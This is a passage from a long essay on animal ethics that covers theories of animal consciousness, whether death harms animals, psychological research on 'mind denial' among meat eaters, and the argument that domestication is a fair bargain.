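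This would be a good reason if Yudkowsky had described the process, but the defender says he has not published the full list of its components. Even a complete explanation of why people talk about pain might not explain pain. Chickens do not discuss consciousness, so we should expect them to lack whatever part of the human brain produces such discussions, but it remains to be shown that this part also produces pain.

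### Which animals can represent a mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that people commonly think experiments can reveal whether an animal has theory of mind, the capacity to represent mental states, but doubt that they can settle whether it is sentient. In work published around 2000, Carruthers argued that conscious feeling requires theory of mind. If that were true, experiments on theory of mind could help to show which animals feel.

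The evidence for apes has improved since Premack and Woodruff tested the chimpanzee Sarah. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes films of a person looking for something that had moved while he was away. The apes tended to look towards where he would wrongly expect to find it. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, let three bonobos watch someone hide a treat under one of several cups. A human partner, who would share the find, saw the hiding only some of the time. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when he had not seen it, so they seem to have kept track of what he didn't know and acted to inform him.

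The experiment used only three bonobos, all with long experience of people, and they might have learned to point whenever a barrier had blocked somebody's view, without thinking about what that person knew. It also concerned their understanding of someone else's mind, whereas the theories require an animal to represent its own mental states. Carruthers thinks that animals can do this only by applying to themselves their ability to read other minds, so evidence of either ability is some evidence of the other. In his 2019 book he found little evidence of mindreading outside the primates.

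On a theory that makes feeling depend on mindreading, this evidence would put the boundary of suffering somewhere between bonobos and pigs. A bonobo with a broken leg would suffer, but a pig with the same injury and much the same behaviour would not, because it cannot work out what a partner has seen. This boundary is strange because knowing what a partner has seen has no obvious connection with what a broken leg feels like. The theory might even count chickens as able to suffer if, as some researchers think, they can take another's visual perspective.

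### What Carruthers came to believe

Carruthers has since abandoned the argument of *Brute Experience*. In a note added to a reprint of the paper, he writes that he no longer accepts its theory of consciousness or its moral premise that nonconscious pains are inappropriate objects of sympathy. He gave up the moral premise in 1999, and in 2000 he published a new higher-order theory, on which consciousness requires only a capacity for higher-order thought about an experience.

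Carruthers changed his mind again in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). According to the philosopher Jonathan Simon's review of the book, also titled *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers now favours global workspace theory. On this theory, a perception or feeling becomes conscious when the brain holds it in working memory and so makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for reasoning, planning and speech. A creature doesn't need to think about its own mind for this to happen. Carruthers accepts that many species have some kind of central workspace, but he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether those animals are conscious.

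Carruthers's reason is that people pick out conscious feeling from the inside, as "this sort of thing". His blog post *The Positive Semantic Argument* compares this to someone moving to a new city who says of one neighbourhood, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!", without being able to say exactly what makes it so. Whether a second neighbourhood is of the same sort depends on whether someone with the same dispositions would judge it so after seeing it. To ask whether a monkey has states of "this sort", we would have to imagine the monkey making such a judgment about its own experiences, but a monkey that could do that would have a very different mind from a real one. Carruthers concludes that the question has no answer for monkeys or human infants, and that someone who knew everything about how a monkey's mind works would have nothing left to find out.

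Simon doubts this. A word can refer to a natural category even if the people who use it cannot say where the category's boundaries lie. If "conscious" refers to a definite kind of brain process, then pigs either have that process or do not, though we may not know which. Simon also sees a tension in the book, because Carruthers argues for global workspace theory partly on the ground that consciousness is all or nothing, but then concludes that there is sometimes no fact about whether infants have it. Barcellos also argues that the position contains contradictions, and that scientists should keep studying animal consciousness.

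Carruthers's new view has very different moral consequences from his old one. He now thinks that consciousness may not be what makes pain matter. An animal's pain could instead be bad because the animal wants it to stop, where "wants" refers to the state's role in the animal's mind and behaviour, whether or not there is a fact about how the pain feels. He presents this as one reasonable account among others and does not refute the utilitarian view that only felt pleasure and pain matter. On that view, as he recognises, it would sometimes be indeterminate whether a pig's pain is bad. If wanting is enough, however, the argument against industrial farming needs only a small change. It can rest on the fact that the pig has a pain it wants to be rid of, which the farmer can foresee. Carruthers can still deny that people owe the pig anything directly, because his contractual theory of morality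 excludes animals on other grounds.

People unsure which theory of consciousness is correct still have to decide how to act. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* to help the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, decide which animals to spend money on helping. He found no existing theory satisfying, so he looked at animals' behaviour and brains and at arguments that consciousness needs a particular structure, such as a cortex. He concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be.

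Muehlhauser warned that his probabilities were "made-up" and hard to justify. When he watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw, the crab looked so nonchalant that he at first felt it could not be conscious, but then he thought that a crab in agony might look like that. His report is a careful non-specialist's judgment, but it shows that someone can take sceptical theories seriously without becoming confident that chickens feel nothing.

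### Whether death can harm an animal

Suppose a pig has lived well on pasture, and the farmer kills it in its sleep with a gas it cannot detect. The pig feels no fear or pain, so the argument from suffering does not count against the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other reasons for thinking it wrong. The farmer may violate a right to life, treat the pig as a mere tool, interfere with the exercise of its natural capacities, or deprive it of a life worth living. Nearly everyone accepts some killing, for instance to save a child from an attacking bear or to spare a cat from unending agony. People disagree about killing a healthy animal for food when they could eat something else.

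One way to defend killing farm animals is to argue that they do not have the kind of mind that death can harm. The American philosopher David Velleman holds this view of animals such as cows. He argues that a human life is more than a sum of good and bad moments, because the order and meaning of events matter. A person who learns from an early failure and later succeeds has a better life than one who has the same pleasures in the opposite order. Death can therefore harm people by making their lives worse as a whole, for instance by ending a life's work just before it succeeds. A cow, on his view, cannot care about its life as a whole. It fares well or badly only at particular moments, and after its death there is no moment at which it fares badly.

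The philosopher Christopher Belshaw distinguishes desires that give a person a reason to go on living, such as the desire to see a daughter grow up, from desires that merely assume one will be alive, such as the desire to have lunch if one is around at lunchtime. He thinks that animals have only the second kind, so death does not frustrate anything they were living for, though he accepts that it is wrong to hurt them. Other writers require long-term goals, or at least the capacity to form them, for killing to be wrong.

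Velleman and Belshaw are probably right that a pig does not plan its old age, and they may be right that a person who dies in the middle of a project loses something a pig cannot lose. But the pig could still lose something, and ordinary decisions about pets suggest that it does. Suppose a young dog will die painlessly tonight unless a vet operates, and the operation will give it a sore week followed by ten happy years. Most owners would think the operation good for the dog. If a dog loses nothing by dying, the operation gives it a sore week and saves it from no harm, so letting it die should be better for it. Belshaw could reply that owners pay for such operations mainly for their own sake. No doubt some do, but an owner about to emigrate and give the dog away could still have reason to save it for the dog's sake.

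A newborn baby also has no plans or life story. If death harms only those who have plans, a baby's death harms its parents but not the baby. If death harms the baby because it has a story ahead of it, then what matters is the future that death takes away, and a pig has a future too.

### How much a death takes away

On the deprivation view, death is bad for an individual to the extent that it takes away a good life the individual would otherwise have had. An animal can be worse off for dying even if it does not understand death or want to avoid it, just as a child who loses an inheritance without ever hearing of it is worse off.

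On this view, how much an animal loses by being killed depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the farmer would otherwise have killed a pig tomorrow, killing it today deprives it of a single day. To judge what pigs lose from the practice of slaughter, one has to compare it with letting them live out their lives under good care. For a lame broiler whose remaining life would be miserable whatever anyone did, death may be no loss, and may even be a relief.

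The deprivation view also seems to imply that a newborn loses more by dying than a twenty-year-old, because it has more years ahead of it, yet most people think the death of the twenty-year-old is worse. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan explains this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) by what he calls time-relative interests. On his account, how much a future good matters to someone now depends both on how good it is and on how closely they are connected with the later self who would enjoy it. These connections are mental, such as memories that will last, intentions that one will carry out later, and a character and desires that persist. A healthy adult has many such connections with the person he will be in ten years, while a newborn has very few. An animal's connections with its later self are probably weaker than an adult human's, so McMahan thinks it has a weaker interest in continuing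 to live, though it still has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both he and Elizabeth Harman reject the claim that animals' minds make it wrong to hurt them but not to kill them.

On the deprivation view, we can calculate the loss by multiplying the number of years taken away by how good each would have been. On McMahan's view, we also multiply by the strength of the connection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The connection changes over time and is usually weaker for the distant future, but a single average is enough for illustration.

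The numbers in the table are invented, and are for individuals who die painlessly and would otherwise have had a good life. One unit stands for a good year in the life of an adult human.

| | Years lost | Good per year | Loss on the deprivation view | Connection | Loss with time-relative interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pig | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
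| Human aged 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |

On the deprivation view, the pig's death is about 1/11 as bad for it as the human's death is for the human, or 1/40 as bad after allowing for weaker connections. For the broiler, the fractions are 1/80 and 1/720. On Velleman's or Belshaw's view, the fraction would be zero for both animals.

A newborn with eighty good years ahead of it and a connection of 0.05 would lose 80 units on the deprivation view, twice as much as the forty-year-old. With time-relative interests it would lose 4, a ninth of the forty-year-old's loss. McMahan's account therefore ranks the adult's death as worse, as most people expect, but it makes the newborn's death seem far less serious than they think it is. He also holds that killing any person is equally wrong, however many years they have left, because persons are owed equal respect. This makes killing a seventy-year-old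 as wrong as killing a younger adult, but it does not apply to a newborn, which is not yet a person in his sense. He admits that this is hard to accept.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. If a pig's connection with its future is 0.5, its loss doubles to 1.8. Researchers could learn more about how long pigs remember things and how far ahead they look, but no experiment can show how good a year of a pig's life is compared with a year of a person's. If the broiler's remaining years would be slightly bad, at minus 0.1 each, its death spares it half a unit on the deprivation view. This gives a farmer little defence of the killing, since it depends on his keeping the birds badly.

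With these numbers, the deaths of 720 broilers would be as bad as the death of one adult human, and people kill tens of billions of chickens a year. Someone who adds up harms to different individuals therefore cannot dismiss the killing of chickens merely because each death is a small loss. Many philosophers would refuse to add harms in this way, and would deny that any number of chickens could outweigh a person.

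If an animal has only weak psychological connections to its future self, that is a reason to count its death as less bad for it, but not its pain. Suppose a farmer feeds a piglet something that will make its joints ache a year later. The piglet may be only weakly connected to the pig that will feel the ache, but the ache will be just as bad when it comes. So an animal that lives largely in the present may lose less by dying than a person does, but still suffer as much from the same pain.

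People who think in terms of rights need not let the size of the loss decide whether killing is wrong. Regan imagined a lifeboat that will sink unless one occupant is thrown overboard, and thought it should be the dog rather than any of the humans, because death would harm a human more. But he held that nobody may kill a dog, or a pig, merely because other people would benefit. Utilitarians do have to weigh the loss, and would compare a pig's 0.9 units with the pleasure of eating it and whatever happens after its death. Some argue that the farmer can make up for the loss by raising another contented pig in its place, a claim known as replaceability.

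### What people think about torture and killing

Most of these arguments appeal at some point to what most people would think. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked people directly in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*. In the first of three studies, 149 people from the United States and Canada compared someone who tortures victims for fun and lets them go with someone who shoots them painlessly for fun. Some participants read about animals and others about humans. They answered on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). The average was 3.00 for animals, on the torture side of the midpoint of 4, and 4.53 for humans, on the killing side.

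In the second study, 161 psychology students at the University of Warwick judged the torture and killing of eleven kinds of animal, from ants to orangutans, and eleven humans, including a baby, a doctor and themselves. They also rated how far each could think and plan, which psychologists call agency, and how far it could feel, which they call experience. The students considered torture worse than killing for every animal and, less strongly, for seven of the eleven humans. They had no clear preference for the doctor, the teacher, the accountant and the chief executive. The results for humans were not what the researchers had predicted, and they contradict those of the first study. One possible reason is that a particular person's torture is easier to imagine than that of people in general.

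Judgments moved 0.21 points towards killing being worse for each additional point of perceived agency on a five-point scale, and 0.12 points towards torture being worse for each additional point of perceived experience. Even the difference between no agency and the highest possible rating corresponds to less than one point on the 0-to-5 scale used for the judgments. If the victim was human, judgments moved another 0.32 points towards killing being worse, after accounting for the ratings of mind.

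This fits the philosophers' idea that death is a greater loss for a being that plans, while pain depends on being able to feel. But the result is correlational, because nobody changed how much agency the students saw in a cow to test whether their judgments would change too. The students' answers about themselves also don't fit the pattern well. They gave themselves some of the highest ratings for agency, yet judged that torturing them would be much more wrong than killing them.

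In the third study, half of another 163 students judged which of two killings was worse, and the other half judged which of two tortures was worse, for every pair drawn from a person, an orangutan, a dog, an octopus, a cow, a pigeon and an ant. Perceived experience predicted how strongly they condemned both acts, while perceived agency predicted neither. Ratings of experience and agency were so closely correlated, at 0.82, that their effects are hard to separate. The link between agency and killing therefore rests on the second study, which needs to be replicated. Once the researchers accounted for perceived experience, whether the victim was human still affected judgments of killing but hardly affected judgments of torture.

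Studies like these can correct philosophers who misreport common opinion. For example, the students' views of torture largely followed how much they thought the victim could feel, so it would be wrong to claim that ordinary people care only about species. They don't judge killing by mental capacities alone, either.

These studies cannot show that the common opinion is correct. Most participants were young British women studying psychology, but even a representative sample could not show this. People can misjudge animal minds. The students in the third study, for example, rated ants as slightly better at thinking than pigeons. The participants' moral judgments also come from a society that routinely kills animals but officially disapproves of cruelty to them, so their belief that torture is worse than killing may partly reflect the practice it seems to justify.

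Myers and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing farmed animals with others. The students considered torture worse than killing for both, but the gap was smaller for farmed animals. The researchers thought the norms of farming might explain this. But if people had only grown used to slaughter, we would expect killing a cow to seem less bad, which would widen the gap. Perhaps they have also grown used to the suffering of farmed animals.

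The scale in the first two studies measured only which act was worse. Someone can think that torturing a pig is much worse than shooting it and still think that nobody should shoot it without a good reason.

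## Why people see less mind in the animals they eat

People's views on harming an animal depend partly on how much mind they see in it, and eating the animal may change how much they see. Most people who eat meat also like animals and dislike hurting them, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) give the example of the United States, where 39 per cent of households owned a dog and slaughterhouses killed about nine billion land animals a year.

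The usual explanation draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. People find it unpleasant to act against their own beliefs, and try to end the discomfort by changing what they do or what they think. Someone troubled by eating pork can give it up, avoid thinking about pigs at dinner, tell herself that people need meat, or come to believe that pigs do not feel very much. Psychologists call the last response mind denial. She rates the pig's mind lower because she eats pigs, not because she has learned anything new about them. Mind denial differs from honest mistakes, such as missing a fish's pain because the fish makes no sound.

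### Rating a cow before lunch

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people dried beef or dried nuts, then asked them about animals in general and about a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly, through its effect on another judgment. This is stronger evidence that eating beef makes people care less about cows than that it makes people see less mind in cows.

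In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked psychology students at an Australian university to rate 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. The students also said whether they would eat each animal. The researchers left out eight vegetarians and averaged the ratings for each animal. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing the students tended to be to eat it (a correlation of -0.42). Perceived mind correlated more strongly with how bad they would feel about eating the animal (0.77) and how wrong they thought it would be (0.80).

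These correlations do not show that eating an animal lowers anyone's opinion of its mind. People may prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, and a prawn probably has a simpler mind than a gorilla.

The researchers then varied what people knew about two similar animals. They showed 66 meat eaters a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep, each surrounded by grass. They said that one animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and that the other would go to an abattoir to be killed and butchered for supermarkets. The participants rated each animal on fifteen mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08.

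The questions about the animal bound for slaughter always came second, so people might have given it lower ratings because they were bored or used to the questions. But 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost identically, at 5.06 and 5.07, which suggests the order did not cause the lower ratings.

In another experiment, 120 students who thought they were helping with consumer research rated how much mind a cow or a sheep has. About twenty minutes later, they agreed to eat whatever the researchers served, which might be meat. Each student then sat in front of a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat and wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat and others an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, the students rated the animal they had written about. Those expecting meat gave it an average of 4.03, compared with 4.31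 for the animal they had rated at the start. Among those expecting an apple, the average hardly changed, from 4.40 to 4.38.

This is the best evidence that people have a motive for mind denial. Both groups had written about turning animals into meat, so thinking about harm or about animals as products does not explain the difference between them. Only the students about to eat the meat had a reason to hope that the animal felt less.

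It is less clear that thinking so made them feel better. The two groups reported similar moods. Students who lowered their ratings more reported slightly less negative emotion (a correlation of -0.19), but a bad mood might itself make people think more about an animal's feelings.

It is also unclear why the students expecting an apple did not lower their ratings, since merely reading about slaughter had lowered people's ratings in the earlier experiment. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could avoid words like "killed" and "butchered", and that getting an apple let them forget their own meat eating for a while. Both suggestions are plausible, but they did not test either one.

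### How well the results hold up

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey of 32 animals and the experiment with the cow and the sheep, using 959 American meat eaters with an average age of 40. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. Again, the more mind people saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (correlation of -0.45), the worse they felt about eating it (0.80) and the more wrong they thought it was (0.83). The abstract swaps two of the original figures, 0.77 and 0.80, but the main text agrees with the 2012 paper.

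People in the replication also rated the animal bound for slaughter lower than the grazing one, with an effect size (d) of 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original. Here d is the average change in a person's ratings divided by how much that change varied between people. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.30 means about 62 per cent of people rated the animal bound for slaughter lower and 38 per cent rated it higher.

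Jacobs and colleagues did not attempt the experiment with the roast meat, so the best evidence for a motive still comes from 120 students at one university.

In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) ran two similar online studies with American meat eaters, who first chose a meat dish to cook in the coming week. The researchers showed them a cow or a pig in a field, and at another point in the session reminded them of slaughter. The reminder was usually a picture of the animal at slaughter with a description, but about half the participants in the second study saw only the animal in the field, with a text about its slaughter.

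| Experiment | Reminder | People | Rating without reminder | Rating with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | Text | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Same text | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | Picture of slaughter and text | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | Picture of slaughter and text | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | Text about slaughter only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 |

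In points on the scale, ratings fell slightly more in Tan and colleagues' first study than in the replication. Their reported d of 0.15 is about half the replication's, but their figures imply that they divided the fall by the standard deviation of people's ratings, not of the changes in those ratings. They also varied whether the reminder came first or second, which is another reason to think that order does not explain the results.

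The text without a picture of slaughter made no significant difference. The reason is unclear, because 115 people are too few to detect such a small effect reliably, and this study asked about cows or pigs in general instead of the animal in the picture.

A fall of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale is small. Bastian and colleagues averaged capacities ranging from pain and hunger to planning and pride, so the score could have fallen without anyone doubting that a cow feels pain. But the participants had eaten meat for most of their lives, and the researchers suggest that repeated discomfort may gradually lead to a fixed view of farm animals as having little mind. If so, a single reminder in a laboratory would add only a little to a much larger effect. That is possible, but an hour-long experiment cannot show it.

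### Who denies mind most

Tan and colleagues found that neither compassion nor a feeling of solidarity with animals predicted how far people's ratings fell. This is unexpected if mind denial relieves a conflict between caring about animals and eating them, because the meat eaters who care most should then do it most. Perhaps people who care a great deal put up with the conflict, or have already stopped eating meat and so were not in the study.

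Other traits did predict the fall, but they differed between the two studies. In the first, ratings fell more among people who scored low on openness to ideas and experience or had more volatile emotions. The researchers expected volatility and low scores on the intellectual side of openness to predict the fall again in the second study, but neither did. Instead, the fall was greater among people who scored low on the artistic and imaginative side of openness, were less able to regulate their emotions, or were more committed to eating meat. The researchers tested dozens of traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links are probably due to chance. The link with commitment to meat makes the most sense, because people who cannot imagine giving up meat have fewer other ways to end the conflict.

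### Labelling an animal as food

A person might see less mind in an animal without feeling guilty about it. Bratanova and colleagues told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo that lives in Papua New Guinea. Some read only about the animal, and others also read that it often dies when storms knock it out of trees. A third group read that local people collect and cook the kangaroos killed this way, and a fourth read that local people hunt and cook them. None of the readers had been to Papua New Guinea, and presumably none had eaten a tree kangaroo.

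In a study by Bratanova and colleagues, people who read that a kangaroo was food thought it would suffer less if harmed, whether hunters or storms had killed it. Reading that it had died made no difference unless they also read that people ate it. Bratanova and colleagues conclude that when people class an animal as food, they think about its flavour and tenderness and less about its capacity to suffer. The researchers think the wish to avoid discomfort also plays a part, since people who eat beef both class cattle as food and have a reason to play down the animals' suffering.

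Labelling could explain why reading about an abattoir lowers mind ratings. It explains less well why the ratings differed between students waiting for roast meat and students waiting for an apple, because both groups had just written about animals as food.

Comparing meat eaters with vegetarians offers another test, because vegetarians have no need to justify eating meat. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), 41 students at the University of York placed photographs of animals on two scales, one for the capacity to think and plan and one for the capacity to feel. On the combined scale of 0 to 200, vegetarians and vegans gave a set of eight animals an average of 118, and meat eaters gave them 98. Both groups rated pigs, cows, tuna and chickens about 12 points lower than dogs, horses, dogfish and peacocks. The researchers had expected only the meat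 eaters to do this, as earlier studies had found.

The study included only 19 vegetarians and vegans, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The vegetarians may also have learned to class pigs as food before they stopped eating them. Still, the result suggests that something other than a current appetite for meat lowers the ratings of farmed animals. Some of the gap in ratings may reflect real differences, since a dog may well have a richer mind than a tuna.

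Meat eaters also gave lower ratings than vegetarians to animals that hardly anyone in Britain eats, such as chimpanzees and spiders. Since eating pork gives people no reason to see less mind in chimpanzees, the difference may arise because people who see more mind in animals are more likely to give up meat, or because giving up meat makes people more interested in all animals. As in other research, close relatives of humans got the highest ratings, about 87 points above distant ones, which is seven times the gap between food animals and others.

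### Preferring not to know

People who would rather not think about a pig's mind can avoid learning about it. Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) call this strategic ignorance in *Unpalatable truths*, though they do not assume it is deliberate. Among 311 British meat eaters, those more committed to meat were more likely to say they would rather not know about the sentience of food animals (a correlation of 0.26).

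To test whether people who love meat simply find animals boring, researchers offered meat eaters in Britain and the United States scientific articles about pigs and dogs. People more committed to meat were less interested in evidence that pigs are intelligent, but no less interested in evidence that dogs are intelligent or in evidence that pigs lack some ability.

The researchers also invited 707 meat eaters to browse a website, either a scientific article or an online butcher's shop. Pop-up windows gave facts about animals, such as that pigs can use tools or that chickens feel pain. People more committed to eating meat closed the windows about food animals faster than other participants did, but not the windows about dogs, cats and horses. They were not significantly less likely to follow a link for more information, but hardly anyone followed the links.

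These effects are also small, and the researchers measured commitment to meat instead of changing it, so they cannot show that this commitment causes the avoidance. But people's behaviour on the website is some evidence that does not depend on what they say about themselves. The researchers also noticed that even committed meat eaters were fairly open to reading about clever pigs.

Learning that pigs are clever may not change people's views on eating them, however. In a study by Piazza and Loughnan that Leach and colleagues describe, people thought of either pigs, which they ate, or tapirs, which they did not, as intelligent and inquisitive or as lacking these traits. Those who thought of the animal as intelligent saw more mind in it, whether it was a pig or a tapir. This affected their views on whether people may farm and eat tapirs, but not pigs. Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan (2023),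 in *Inhuman animals*, conclude that seeing less mind in an animal reduces concern for it, but seeing more mind in it does not reliably restore that concern. They also mention two exceptions to the usual pattern. Pig farmers who thought pigs more capable of hunger were no more concerned about them, and environmental activists who ate meat showed no less concern for farmed animals.

### Beliefs and shopping

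Kisley (2026), in *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors*, surveyed 343 Americans and found that those who thought animals had richer and more important emotions reported avoiding more products and events, such as leather, feather bedding, rodeos and products tested on animals. These beliefs explained about 14 per cent of the differences in how much people reported avoiding, beyond what age, gender and education explained.

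To study food, Kisley had to recruit people who had described themselves as vegetarian or vegan, because most of the first group ate everything. Among the 251 new participants, those with stronger beliefs in animal emotions again tended to avoid more animal products. But nearly a third of the 251 said they generally avoided none of beef, pork, chicken, fish, eggs and milk. Researchers who compare vegetarians with meat eaters usually rely on what people call themselves, which may not match what they eat.

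The surveys cannot show whether belief or behaviour came first. Someone might stop buying leather because she thinks cows have feelings, or come to think so after stopping. People may also see less mind in cows simply because they know less about them. Few people keep cows as pets, and half of the participants in Kisley's first survey said their pets' behaviour had most influenced their beliefs.

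### Whether appetite discredits the intuition

A judge who owns shares in a company may be right to rule in its favour, but her ruling is poor evidence that the company should have won. Similarly, if people who enjoy meat would feel that the suffering of farmed animals hardly matters whether or not this was true, their feeling is weak evidence that it is true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where it comes from.

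The American economist Bryan Caplan and the American philosopher Michael Huemer debated such an intuition online in 2016. Caplan accepts that animals feel pain but finds it intuitively obvious that the pain of creatures much less intelligent than humans matters very little. He notes that hardly anyone, including vegetarians, worries about the vast number of insects that people kill by driving and building houses. Huemer thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels, however intelligent the creature feeling it is. He also distrusts intuitions that excuse what most people around us already do and enjoy.

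Mind-denial experiments give Huemer only limited support. They show that appetite slightly lowers people's ratings of an animal's mind, but Caplan's claim is about how much an animal's pain matters once we agree that it feels pain. The experiment with dried beef is more relevant because the beef directly reduced people's moral concern.

The comparison of pigs and tapirs helps him more. If intelligence determines how much an animal's suffering matters, people who learn that pigs are intelligent should become more reluctant to eat them, as people did with tapirs. They did not, which suggests that many people apply the principle only to animals they do not want to eat. Caplan could reply that he applies it consistently, since even a clever pig is far less intelligent than a person. His principle might still be true, but he could not support it by citing how many meat eaters agree with him.

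Caplan's example of insects is harder to explain by appetite, since few Americans eat them. People do have another motive for thinking that insects don't matter, which is that it would be very difficult to live without killing any. But the evidence that insects feel pain is also much weaker than the evidence that pigs do, and that is a respectable reason to treat the two differently. So someone can be unconcerned about insects without thinking that pain matters less in unintelligent animals.

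Vegetarians also have motives that could affect how they see animal minds. Someone who has given up bacon and argued with her family about it would not like to learn that pigs feel nothing. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians and vegans may be motivated to see more mind in exploited animals as a way of recognising their moral standing. The vegetarians in the 2012 study did not raise their ratings of an animal's mind when it was bound for the abattoir, but they rated both animals higher than the meat eaters did. The study does not show which group was more accurate.

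The two groups are in slightly different positions, however. A person who gives up meat because she thinks that pigs suffer formed that belief while she still liked pork, so she had a motive to reject it and only later gained a motive to keep it. This does not apply to people who give up meat for other reasons and only afterwards become convinced that pigs suffer. In the York study, eight of the 19 vegetarians and vegans gave ethics or animal welfare as their reason, while the others gave the environment, health or family and culture.

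A successful debunking argument would mean that people cannot reject the case against industrial farming simply because that case feels wrong to them, but it would not show that the suffering of pigs matters a great deal. Those who reject the case would need a reason, such as Kant's or Carruthers's, and would have to defend it on its merits. Vegetarians likewise cannot rely on how obvious their view seems to them.

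People who eat meat and people who don't can both check their beliefs about animal minds against evidence that doesn't depend on their diets. For example, hungry pigs avoid a box containing apples when the box is filled with carbon dioxide. Such experiments can't settle how much the pigs' suffering matters, but meat eaters can check whether appetite is affecting their answer by asking what they would think of a pig shed if it held equally intelligent tapirs, which they neither eat nor keep as pets.

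## Whether domestication is a fair bargain

Even after checking that appetite isn't distorting his view of pigs, someone may think that a contented pig benefits from people's taste for pork, because it would never have lived without it. Suppose a farmer keeps pigs and chickens outdoors, gives them shelter, feed and a vet's care, and leaves their tails and beaks uncut. She sends the chickens to slaughter at thirteen weeks and the pigs at about six months. Legally, "free-range" applies only to poultry and requires only some access to the outdoors, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for farms like hers, which let animals live fairly natural lives with some protection from weather and predators.

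### Taming and domestication

Domestication is selective breeding over many generations that makes animals tolerate people and depend on them. Taming happens within one animal's life. An elephant caught young and trained is tame, but its calves will be born wild. A ranch bull may be dangerous to approach even though people have bred its ancestors for thousands of years.

In *Animals and Human Society* (Manning and Serpell, 1994), the British zoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock writes that people can tame any mammal if they take it from its mother early enough. Social species are more likely to stay tame as adults, which is probably why hunters kept wolf pups for life but not foxes. Livestock farming began about 9,000 years ago in western Asia, where wild food was running short. Meat soon rotted in the heat, so people stored it by keeping animals alive. Clutton-Brock describes a tame animal as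 one that lets people handle it and does not see itself as prey.

### Trust and domination

The British anthropologist Tim Ingold (1994), in *From trust to domination*, objects to the usual story that people rose above nature and brought wild animals under control. Many hunting peoples do not think of their prey as wild or as trying to escape. They believe that an animal gives itself to a hunter who has treated its kind well and stays away from one who tries to force it. Ingold calls this relation trust, meaning that one depends on others while leaving them free to act otherwise.

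Herders also depend on their animals and care for them, but they decide when the animals move, breed and die. Ingold calls this domination. He compares it to slavery rather than to operating a machine, because a whip works only on a creature that can feel and resist. In his view, herders recognise as much as hunters do that animals have wills of their own, but they overcome those wills where hunters respect them. He considers neither relation more advanced.

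This may be a good account of what hunters believe, but it does not describe how elk behave. *Animal Autonomy and Intermittent Coexistences* (Stépanoff, Marchina and colleagues, 2017) cites critics who point out that wild animals run away from hunters, whereas livestock live beside their herders every day. On this view, herders and their animals do trust each other, but hunters only imagine such trust. The Yukaghir hunter who moves and smells like an elk evidently does not expect the elk to give itself up. Ingold thinks it arrogant to tell hunters that they have misunderstood their own relations with animals, but hunters' beliefs do not settle whether an elk is willing to die.

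Stépanoff and colleagues also doubt that domination describes herding well. In fieldwork in Siberia and Mongolia, they found that many herders leave their animals to look after themselves. The Eveny of Kamchatka turn their horses loose in a valley for the winter and search for them in spring. Most of the horses readily return to working with people, though some stallions turn wild. The Tozhu of southern Siberia let their reindeer wander and draw them back with salt. They also install urinals in camp, because reindeer like the salt in human urine. *Architectures of domestication*, by Anderson, Loovers and colleagues, similarly rejects a sharp division between domestication as domination and as mutual benefit.

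Herders control their animals to very different degrees. A free-range farmer controls hers less than the manager of a crowded shed, but she still decides when they die. The defence of domestication as a bargain is mainly an attempt to justify that decision.

### The bargain argument

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Covenant of the Wild*, the American journalist Stephen Budiansky argued that domestication was a natural product of evolution, not a human invention. In his account, some animals have joined humans for food and protection since the end of the last Ice Age. First Things' *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, also a review of the book, calls this strategy extraordinarily successful, though these species can no longer survive without people. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott speaks of an implicit social contract between people and some domesticated animals.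 The argument has roughly these steps.

1. Farmed animals exist in large numbers, with people to feed and protect them, only because people eat them.
2. If the animals have good lives, the practice benefits them as well as people.
3. Whoever has benefited from such a practice should do their part in it.
4. The animals' part is to die for food.

Therefore people may kill and eat animals that have had good lives.

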